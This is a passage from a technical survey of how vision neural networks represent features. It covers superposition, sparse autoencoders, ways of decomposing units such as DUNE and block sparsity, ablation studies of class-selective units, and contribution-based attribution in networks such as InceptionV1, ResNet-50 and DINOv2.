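The rotated network therefore classifies every image exactly as before. The rotation changes only how the information is divided among the axes. Each new axis is a weighted sum of 256 channels, and the squared weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. A channel that reaches 80 for a car adds or subtracts only about 5 on a typical new axis, and the other 255 channels also contribute.

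The two findings can both be true, because one rests on a few top images, while Network Dissection uses a much larger sample, the top 0.5 per cent of all positions. Many units fire rarely but strongly, so the highest values on a random axis may come from one or two channels that happen to have large weights, and the top images would then share a theme. The larger sample mixes the themes of many channels. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits what the experiments with human subjects showed about judging a unit by its extremes.

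The rotation test shows that AlexNet's channels align much better with nameable concepts than random directions do. Random directions are a weak comparison, though, because some carefully chosen directions could align even better than the channels. The test might also fail to count a concept spread over five channels, both before and after the rotation.

### Units with unrelated meanings

Unit 55 of InceptionV1's mixed4e layer responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images synthesized for the unit show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a feature common to all three, such as a pair of round, shiny shapes. Olah and colleagues conclude that no subtle shared property connects them, and they call such a unit polysemantic. A unit that responds to dogs' heads facing either way is not polysemantic, because both orientations belong to one concept.

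Polysemantic units make weights much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can separate these by looking at it.

A unit can respond to unrelated things even when the network has already separated them. InceptionV1 has a car detector in mixed4c, but the next layer spreads the car feature over dog units. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves channels for more important tasks. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few traced circuits, and training could have mixed the features for other reasons.

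### Three features in two channels

A small example shows how a layer can store more features than it has channels. Give three features directions 120 degrees apart in a plane:

$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The layer stores an image as the sum of the directions of its active features. To recover feature $i$, the next layer takes the dot product of the stored point with $d_i$ and applies a ReLU. Since cos 120° = −0.5, each active feature subtracts half its strength from the readings of the other two.

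| Active features | Stored point | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature comes back exactly, because the ReLU removes the negative interference. Two active features come back at half strength, and three cancel completely. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature is independently present in 1 per cent of images, only about 1 per cent of the images that contain any of the three contain more than one. That share rises to 57 per cent if each feature is present in half of all images.

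The stored points in this example have negative coordinates, which a channel can't have after its own ReLU. Superposition is still possible with non-negative channels if the next layer uses different weights for reading. Store the features as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and read them as

$$\max(0,x_1-x_2),\qquad \max(0,x_2-x_1),\qquad \max(0,x_1+x_2-1).$$

The next layer recovers each feature correctly when that feature is active alone at strength 1. But features 1 and 2 together produce the point (1, 1), which the layer decodes as feature 3 alone.

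Real layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular. In the 480-dimensional space of mixed3b, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{480}\approx0.05$. When $m$ other features are active at strength 1, their interference partly cancels and comes to about $\sqrt{m/480}$, which is 0.14 for 10 features and 0.65 for 200. A small negative bias can remove an error of 0.14, but a bias large enough to remove an error of 0.65 would also remove most of the signal.

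### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

If a layer does store features as directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing what they are or how many exist. A sparse autoencoder learns them as the entries $d_i$ of its dictionary. It computes a strength for each entry and rebuilds an activation vector $x$ as $\hat x$:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot x+c_i),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

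Training adjusts $e_i$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ to minimize

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

This objective is close to the one Olshausen and Field used for patches of photographs, but it uses activations instead of pixels and computes the coefficients with a quick formula instead of a search. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, making a direction ten times longer and its strength ten times smaller would leave the reconstruction unchanged but cut the penalty by nine tenths.

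The penalty favours a dictionary of the stored features over a dictionary of the axes. A dictionary containing the three directions at 120 degrees rebuilds feature 2 with one entry, at a penalty of $\lambda$. A dictionary of the two axes, each in both signs, also rebuilds it exactly, but it uses two entries, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty is $1.37\lambda$.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained such dictionaries on the network's first five layers. Each dictionary had two to eight times as many entries as the activations had channels and was trained on 5 billion activations. Large activations were sampled more often because most image positions produce small ones. For each feature, Gorton looked at photographs from ten ranges of activation rather than only the top images.

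The dictionary for mixed3b contained entries that closely match the known curve units. It also contained entries that respond to drawn curves whose orientations fall in several of the gaps between those units' orientations. At least some curve detectors in this layer are therefore directions that combine several channels, so a search through single units would miss them.

The dictionaries also broke up units that had been hard to interpret. Unit 44 of conv2d1 could not be classified in the original Circuits work. The dictionaries split its activity into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. They also split unit 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same angle.

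Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to measure how often they occur. Gorton also wrongly expected features to stay within one of InceptionV1's parallel branches, and so trained on only one branch in each of mixed3a and mixed3b. A later dictionary for the whole of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weights in the 5 × 5 branch. The features already found are still valid, but others must have been missed. Curve detectors were a fortunate choice because they were among the most concentrated features.

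### Are the directions easier to interpret?

Examples can't show that directions are generally more interpretable than units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced human judges with an automatic score so that they could compare hundreds of directions. For each direction $u$, they took the five images with the highest activations and averaged the similarity of all pairs:

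$$II(u)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}(x_j,x_k),\qquad M=5.$$

As printed, the formula divides by $M$ rather than $M^2$, which changes the scale but not the ranking. The similarity came from LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in a separate trained network.

The researchers found their best directions with K-means, an older and simpler method than a sparse autoencoder. It groups activation vectors that point in similar directions into $K$ clusters, and the centre of each cluster serves as a direction. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the first layer they examined, the K-means directions scored higher than both the 256 units and the directions from a sparse autoencoder. The advantage over units held when the test images were less extreme and when the researchers measured similarity by average colour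 or by class label, though it was largest for colour.

Klindt and colleagues then split the units into the 128 with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest, and ran K-means on each half. The directions from both halves scored about equally well. So a unit that is hard to interpret alone can still carry information that is interpretable in combination with other units, as superposition predicts.

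The LPIPS score is a limited substitute for human judgement. When the researchers used it to imitate the choices of participants in the 2023 experiment, it agreed with them reasonably well only in the early layers of a ResNet-50, so the study concentrates on an early layer. Agreement reached at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison may also favour K-means, whose directions are the centres of groups of similar activations. In an early layer, images with similar activations tend to look similar, so K-means may score higher partly because of how it chooses its directions.

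### Splitting a channel without changing the network

A learned dictionary only approximates a layer's activations. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead split a polysemantic channel into parts that add up exactly to the original. They assume that if two concepts activate a channel for different reasons, the activity comes from different channels in the layer below.

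To find polysemantic channels in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, they first picked out candidate channels that contributed to the scores of at least two ImageNet classes. For each class, they calculated how much every channel in the layer below contributed to the candidate on average. They treated the candidate as polysemantic if the two classes' lists of contributions had a cosine below 0.5. This test separates a channel that responds to a feature shared by several dog breeds from one like channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. The two lists for channel 1660 had a cosine of 0.47, just below the cut-off.

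Let $A$ be the channel's incoming weights that matter mainly for clocks, $B$ those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and $S$ the rest. The researchers build one new channel with weights $A+S$ and another with $B+S$. The shared weights now count twice, so a third channel with weights $S$ subtracts one copy:

$$(A+S)+(B+S)-S=A+B+S .$$

The original channel's value comes back exactly, provided the new channels have no ReLU of their own, and the network's output is unchanged.

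On validation photographs of the first class, the channel meant for that class had on average 114 per cent of the original activation, and the other had −9 per cent. On photographs of the second class, the first channel had −21 per cent and the second had 125 per cent. The separation therefore held on new photographs, across all the channels the researchers had identified as polysemantic. But the method handles only two classes at a time and suits late layers best. Because it relies on class labels, it would also miss a polysemantic channel whose two meanings, such as cats' faces and cats' legs, occur in the same class.

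### DUNE divides the weights

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, remove the need for labels. For each unit, their program collects the image positions where it is most active. At each position, it multiplies the unit's weights by the activations of the layer below, channel by channel:

$$c_j=W_j\,q_j .$$

The list $c$ shows where the activation came from. The program scales each list to unit length and groups similar lists with a clustering algorithm. Each group supplies one part of the unit, called a subunit, and every incoming weight $W_j$ goes to the subunit or subunits for which input $j$ clearly matters most. If none stands out, all $K$ subunits receive an equal share, $W_j/K$. The shares always satisfy

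$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}w^{(k)}_j=W_j,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}b^{(k)}=b ,$$

so the subunits add up to the original value before the ReLU, for every possible image.

Suppose a unit responds to both dogs and violins, with invented weights of 2 from a fur channel, 3 from a strings channel and 1 from a channel for the colour brown. A brown dog activates the fur and brown channels, while a brown violin activates the strings and brown channels. The dog subunit gets the fur weight, the violin subunit gets the strings weight, and each gets half of the brown weight.

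| Image | Original unit | Dog subunit | Violin subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Brown violin | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Plain brown surface | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a weakness. Both subunits still respond slightly to brown, because the method can only redistribute weights that already exist.

The main comparison uses the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer, so its figures may not apply to convolutional networks, though the method works on any linear layer or 1 × 1 convolution. Bağcı and colleagues measured whether the 100 images that most activated a unit had similar representations, and whether a single concept could predict the unit's activation on new images. They also measured the network's classification accuracy when each method's reconstruction replaced the layer.

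| Representation | Similarity of top images (0–100) | Correlation of predicted and actual activation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 0.10 | 84.3 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 0.11 | 77.6 |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 0.33 | 81.3 |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 0.32 | 82.9 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 0.34 | 84.3 |

The newer archetypal and matching-pursuit versions both do far better than the basic one, and DUNE's lead over them on the prediction test is small. That test is more demanding than looking at top images because it covers the whole range of activation, and even a correlation of 0.34 corresponds to only about 12 per cent of the variation in a unit's activity. When three vision-language models judged which of two units had the more coherent top images, a matrix factorization method came first and DUNE second, but the factorization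 lowered accuracy to 78.3 per cent.

Arithmetic guarantees that any division of the weights, even a random one, preserves the output, so DUNE's perfect accuracy isn't evidence that its subunits are meaningful. But when Bağcı and colleagues divided the weights at random, the resulting subunits did much worse than DUNE's on all three measures of coherence. Grouping the contributions therefore does find real structure.

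### What each method keeps and costs

The methods answer slightly different questions, and their tests are not interchangeable.

| Study | What it looks for | What it preserves | Main cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton | Directions shared by all images in a layer | An approximation of the activations | Training on 5 billion activations per layer | Selected features, photographs at all strengths, drawn curves |
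| Klindt and colleagues | Centres of groups of activations | The network is unchanged, but the directions need not rebuild the layer | Clustering, with little else to train | Automatic similarity of top images |
| Hesse and colleagues | Two class-related parts of one channel | The exact output | Class labels and an extra layer | Activation on photographs of the two classes |
| Bağcı and colleagues | Several parts of one unit, without labels | The exact output | 26 to 30 hours on one A100 processor for a layer of DINOv2 | Similarity, prediction and model judges |

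If several dog units in the car circuit each carry part of the car feature, DUNE could separate the car component from each unit, but it would not combine these components into one feature. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits of different units may represent the same concept, and that removing the duplicates would make the decomposition inexact. A sparse autoencoder can represent the car feature as one direction across all the units, but its reconstruction of the activations is imperfect.

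An autoencoder's reconstruction errors matter for any claim about the network. In the table for DINOv2, the basic autoencoder's reconstruction loses nearly seven points of accuracy, so the network was using something the dictionary left out. The exact methods avoid this problem, but their subunits are dense, meaning that they are often slightly active or negative where their concept is absent. A full explanation of an image has to include all these small values.

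### The dictionary depends on its settings

Unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves at two very different angles. Gorton's dictionary split it into two single-curve features, as one would hope, but also kept a feature for the double curve. In dictionaries Gorton trained with larger $\lambda$, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger.

The penalty also favours merging features that often occur together, so a stronger penalty doesn't necessarily give a more accurate answer. Suppose a layer represents wheels as (1, 0) and car windows as (0, 1). For an image with both, the penalty is $2\lambda$ if the dictionary uses separate entries, but only $1.41\lambda$ if it has an entry in the direction (1, 1). If cars are common enough, adding that entry to a dictionary with spare capacity will lower the total penalty, whether or not the network treats the combination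 as a feature.

The directions an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting values. Bağcı and colleagues trained each kind of autoencoder on DINOv2 three times with identical data and paired the most similar directions across runs. The average similarity was 13 per cent for the basic version, 81 per cent for a version that keeps a fixed number of active entries, and 87 per cent for the archetypal version, which its designers built for stability. The basic version found largely different directions each time, so one can't read its entries as an inventory of what the network represents.

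DUNE scored 92 per cent, but on an easier test, because DUNE has no random starting values and the researchers compared only subunits of the same original unit. The number of meanings that DUNE finds in a unit also depends partly on a setting the user chooses. The clustering algorithm determines the number of groups, but the user sets the minimum group size, and lowering it produces more subunits. Bağcı and colleagues used this setting to match the number of subunits to the size of the autoencoders' dictionaries.

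### Features that need several dimensions

Curve detectors are harder to count because orientation varies continuously. Suppose a layer represents a curve at angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. A dictionary with $n$ evenly spaced directions, using one at a time, leaves a squared error of up to $\sin^2(180°/n)$. Ten directions leave up to 0.095, 20 leave 0.024 and 40 leave 0.006. Adding directions keeps reducing this maximum error, so the number of "curve detectors" depends on the size of the dictionary and the penalty, even though the layer contains just one circle.

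Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore replace single directions with blocks of $b$ directions that are active or inactive together. Let $z_g$ be the $b$ coordinates of block $g$ and $D_g$ its directions. One version of their method minimizes

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_g z_gD_g\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_g\lVert z_g\rVert_2 .$$

With $b=1$, the penalty is the usual one on single entries. With $b=2$, one block represents the whole circle exactly, and the penalty is the same at every angle because $\sqrt{\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta}=1$. Rotating the directions within a block changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so the block has no preferred axes and only the subspace it spans is meaningful.

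Applied to InceptionV1's curves, a single block with 16 dimensions stayed active at every orientation. Fel and colleagues recorded its contribution $m(\theta)$ as they rotated a drawn curve, and divided it into waves:

$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(p_\omega\cos\omega\theta+q_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big).$$

The first three waves accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The wave with $\omega=1$ distinguishes all orientations, while the one with $\omega=2$ is the same for a curve and that curve rotated by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use the second wave to explain why some families of curve units repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360.

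The single block is good evidence that the curve features belong together, but the waves are weaker evidence of a hidden mechanism. One can write any smooth periodic response as a sum of waves, and a ring of ordinary units with bell-shaped responses would also produce several waves. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the general point, and report that the concentration in the first three differs greatly from a random baseline. Still, the result doesn't show that the ten curve units are secondary to the block, because both describe the same activations.

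If two curve units prefer neighbouring angles, their sum can peak at an angle between them. Gorton's missing detectors, which are dictionary entries that fill such gaps, may therefore be more samples from a continuum that the known units already cover, rather than separate features that earlier researchers overlooked.

Fel and colleagues examined another vision transformer, DINOv3, to see how common such features are. Even blocks with 16 available dimensions effectively used only about three on average. Blocks of two to four directions also described the activations in the fewest bits. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to specify which entries are active. For example, 24 coordinates can come from 8 three-direction blocks or 24 single directions. Choosing the 8 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while choosing the 24 directions out of 12,288 takes about 247.

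These figures depend on the method as well as the network. Once a block is active, the sparsity rule doesn't penalize using more of its dimensions, so two features that often occur together can share a block. A block with three dimensions could represent one concept that varies in three ways, or three concepts that tend to appear together. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun call such a method a hypothesis about how a model's representations are structured, and doubt that block sparsity is the right hypothesis everywhere.

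In a convolutional network, blocks and directions are at least compatible, because a filter in the next layer has a separate direction for each cell of its window. A circle detector, for example, needs a different curve orientation at each point around the rim. Each orientation can be a direction inside the same block, even if no channel or dictionary entry points exactly that way.

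## Does the classification depend on the units that we can interpret?

A unit can have a clear meaning and still make no difference to the network's answer. To claim that a network "uses" its fur detector to recognize dogs, we have to know how much the score for "dog" would change without the detector. This effect on the output differs from how strongly the unit fires and from its class selectivity, which is how much more it fires for one class than for the others. A gallery of the images that activate a unit most does not directly show the unit's effect on the output.

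### Three channels and two classes

These quantities are easiest to separate in the last layer of a network such as InceptionV1 or ResNet-50. There, global average pooling reduces each feature map to its mean, and each class score is a weighted sum of the means:

$$F_k=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}a_k(i,j),\qquad S_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{c,k}F_k .$$

The contribution of channel $k$ to class $c$ is the product $w_{c,k}F_k$. For class selectivity, the studies below use the index

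$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean over all other classes. A unit that treats all classes alike scores 0, and a unit that fires for only one class scores 1.

This example uses a photograph of a dog on a lawn and three channels with invented values. The channels' weights are 0.1, 1 and 2 for "dog", and 0.1, 0.8 and −1 for "cat". The biases are zero.

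| Channel | Mean activation | Class selectivity | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 6 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fur | 3 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Leash | 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The grass channel is the most active, but the fur channel contributes five times as much to the "dog" score. Fur contributes nearly as much to the "cat" score, however, and the network's choice depends only on the differences between scores. The leash channel contributes most to the difference between the "dog" and "cat" scores, although its activation is a twelfth of the grass channel's.

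The scores are 4.6 for "dog" and 2.5 for "cat". Without the fur channel they are 1.6 and 0.1, and without the leash channel they are 3.6 and 3.0. The network answers "dog" in all three cases, so someone who only counted correct answers would conclude that neither channel matters. Without both channels, the scores are tied at 0.6.

One can also apply the class weights at each position before averaging, which gives a map of where the score comes from:

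$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k(i,j).$$

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) made such maps after replacing the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG with global average pooling and similarly modifying GoogLeNet. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. The two maps used the same activations and differed only in the weights.

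### What it means to remove a unit

A unit further from the output acts through several later layers, so no single weight gives its effect. The usual experiment is ablation, in which the experimenter fixes the unit's activation at the same value for every image and observes the effect on the output. The experimenter has to choose the value, how many units to fix at once, and what to measure.

The constant matters because it can put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a unit stays between 4.9 and 5.1 for every image, and the next layer multiplies its value by 2. The unit carries almost no information, but setting it to zero shifts the next layer's sum by about 10, and any damage would come from that shift. Setting the unit to its mean of 5 instead changes the sum by at most 0.2.

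Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed more and more feature maps from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that setting them to zero was significantly less damaging than fixing them at their means. This is probably because many units are usually inactive. If a unit is at 0 in nine tenths of cases and at 10 in the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Fixing many such units at their means would give the next layer weak signals for many features at every position in the image.

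Neither choice fully answers the objection, especially when an experimenter removes hundreds of units together. But the objection applies mainly to drops in accuracy. If a network still classifies well without the units, its unnatural state can't explain that success. A drop is also better evidence that the units matter when it's confined to a few related classes, because a generally disrupted network should do badly on the others too.

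Even a clean ablation can understate a unit's importance. If two units carry the same information, removing only one may have little effect, as with fur and leash above.

### An average can hide a ruined class

Morcos and colleagues asked whether class-selective units matter more than others. They tested a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. They set units to zero one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the effect on test loss, which measures the network's error over all classes.

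For the digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Results were similar with mutual information, which also takes into account a unit's information about several classes. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying such units or synthesizing the inputs that activate them most "may be misleading".

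If that were right, it would undermine much of the work on single units. However, Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A curve detector fires for clocks, cups and wheels, so its class selectivity may be low even if it detects curves perfectly.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment with AlexNet and ResNet-18 and also recorded the accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, unit 115 of the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

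With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers the average by 50/365, about 0.14 points. Removing any single unit changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to lower overall accuracy less, which agrees with the 2018 result of Morcos and colleagues, but to lower accuracy more on the class most affected.

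Picking the worst of 365 classes will exaggerate the damage somewhat, since each class has only 200 test photographs and some class is bound to do badly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, removed one rotated axis at a time, and again took the worst class. Removing the original channels did clearly more damage. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some units matter to most classes, some only to particular classes, and some to none.

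The damage is partly predictable from what a unit detects, so concept labels, despite their faults, carry some information about what a unit is for. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, using how well the unit matched each of Network Dissection's concepts. They fitted it to three trained copies of AlexNet and tested it on two others, where it chose the right class out of 365 for 38.7 per cent of the units.

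The choice of measure thus explains most of the apparent conflict for networks with hundreds of classes, but less of it for CIFAR-10, which has only ten. There, a loss of 50 points in one class would lower the average by 5 points, which is hard to overlook. Some of the remaining difference may come from training. Both groups found that batch normalization leaves less class-specific information in single units. Morcos and colleagues used it in their main convolutional networks, but Zhou and colleagues did not use it in their basic AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues found a stronger effect of the same kind when they randomly switched off half the channels of the last convolutional layer during training. Removing one unit afterwards did much less damage to any class, and far fewer units matched nameable concepts.

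Redundancy may explain some of the rest. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units in a 2018 study, but when they removed many units together, they found signs that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Removing several units shows the dependence more clearly. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units from AlexNet one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Averaged over all classes, removing the first five units lowered accuracy by about 28 percentage points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

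In their 2020 study of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed the recognition of a class. They ranked the units on training photographs and tested the effect of removing sets of them on other photographs. For the chosen class, they measured accuracy at telling that class from all the others, with the two sides weighted equally, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The results for "ski resort" were:

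| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resort against the rest (%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern held on average across all 365 classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. The third row of the table also weakens the objection to ablation, because setting 20 units to zero hardly affected the other scenes.

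Bau and colleagues chose these units because removing them hurt accuracy most, whether or not they were interpretable, so the result alone doesn't show that interpretable units are the important ones. But they also found that units among the four most important for many different classes matched concepts best, while units important to one class or none matched them less well. A tree detector, for example, helps identify parks, forests and ski resorts, so it is important and easy to interpret but would have low class selectivity. Class selectivity is therefore a poor stand-in for interpretability, and evidence that class-selective units are unimportant doesn't suggest that tree detectors are unimportant too.

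Adversarial examples provide further evidence while leaving the network intact. Bau and colleagues made small changes to a photograph of a ski resort so that the VGG-16 classified it as a bedroom. The changes lowered the activity of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised that of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units whose activity changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the false one. The altered photographs are, however, unnatural inputs.

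### Training a network to have fewer selective units

Ablation only shows what a finished network relies on. A network trained differently might not need selective units at all. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added the mean selectivity index $\mu_{SI}$ to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L=L_{\text{classification}}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each value of $\alpha$ and did not apply the penalty or reward to the output layer, since its units have to be class-selective.

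An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. Lowering the selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was the same as in the ordinary network, and it fell below that level only when selectivity was under about 0.10. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at the largest setting the ResNet-18's accuracy was only about 25 per cent.

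The penalty applies to single channels, so training could move class-selective signals to directions that combine several channels. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty. The networks seem to have kept directions that separate the classes in those layers, even where single channels no longer did.

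The experiment shows that a network can do well with unselective units, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective ones. Similarly, a network could learn to work with the eight idealized depthwise kernels, but a finished network still depended on its own kernels. The bedroom and ski-resort results are about finished networks, so the work of Leavitt and Morcos doesn't contradict them.

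Low selectivity also has drawbacks that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data. It also cites a later result by Leavitt and Morcos that more selective networks are more robust to adversarial attacks but less robust to naturally occurring disturbances of the image.

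### Contributions inside ResNet-50

Ablating every unit for every image is slow, and averages over many images hide what a unit did in one of them. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, instead estimate each hidden unit's contribution to the network's highest class score, image by image. The simplest estimate multiplies the unit's value $h_j$ by the gradient of that score $y$:

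$$C_j=h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}.$$

For the pooled channels in the last layer, this estimate is exactly the contribution $w_{c,k}F_k$ from the dog example. In earlier layers it can be wrong. Suppose a unit raises the score one for one until its value reaches 1 and has no effect beyond that. At a value of 3 the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution is zero, although removing the unit would lower the score by 1.

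Integrated Gradients, the researchers' standard method, avoids this by following the unit as the image changes gradually from a baseline $x'$, such as a black picture, to the photograph $x$. With $t$ running from 0 to 1 along the way,

$$C_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dt}\,dt,\qquad \sum_j C_j=y(x)-y(x').$$

In the example, the integral includes the rise from 0 to 1, so it gives the correct contribution of 1. In the second equation, the contributions of a whole layer add up to the change in the score. Melander and colleagues approximate the integral with ten steps and then add up each channel's contributions over all positions. The method doesn't clamp any unit, but the pictures along the path still aren't ordinary photographs.

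They did this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs in selected layers of ResNet-50. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer examined, and became sparser with depth. For a given photograph, many channels fire but far fewer affect the top score. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, since the network uses the activations to score all 1,000 classes, while the contributions concern only one.

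Unlike activations after a ReLU, contributions can be negative. In early layers, a channel that raised the score a lot at some positions also tended to lower it a lot at others. In deeper layers, the two effects became much less correlated. A bright feature map can therefore belong to a channel that lowers the score of the class the network predicts, and a picture of the activations won't show this.

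The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions to find groups of channels that act together, which they call modes. The modes corresponded to ImageNet classes more closely than those of an autoencoder trained on activations, especially in the middle layers. This result is less impressive than it looks because each contribution comes from the gradient of a particular class's score, so the training data contained information about the class even though the autoencoder received no labels.

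Manipulating the channels gives better evidence. For "black widow", removing the 2 per cent of channels with the largest weights in the two best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When the researchers kept only those channels, the network could classify only that class. Across the ImageNet classes, they had to remove fewer channels to stop the network from recognising a class when they chose channels by contribution rather than by activation. The effect of removal increased sharply between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks.

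The contrast was even stronger in a vision transformer. In its deeper half, removing the channels most active for a class hurt the classification of other classes more than that of the class itself. Apparently some of these channels made the model less likely to predict the class.

Some modes have recognizable content. For example, two modes associated with "violin" in the seventh layer of ResNet-50 respond to features such as shiny wood and hands, and they pick out the same features in photographs of other classes. Autoencoders with different random starting values gave nearly identical results when the researchers added together all the modes related to a class, which is a weaker kind of stability than finding the same individual modes each time.

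### Would other photographs give the same channels?

Any list of "the channels for crocodiles" also depends on the photographs used to find it. If most of the crocodiles are on riverbanks, the list may include channels for mud or birds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods for finding such circuits can give quite different answers when a few examples change, and proposes a way to guarantee stability.

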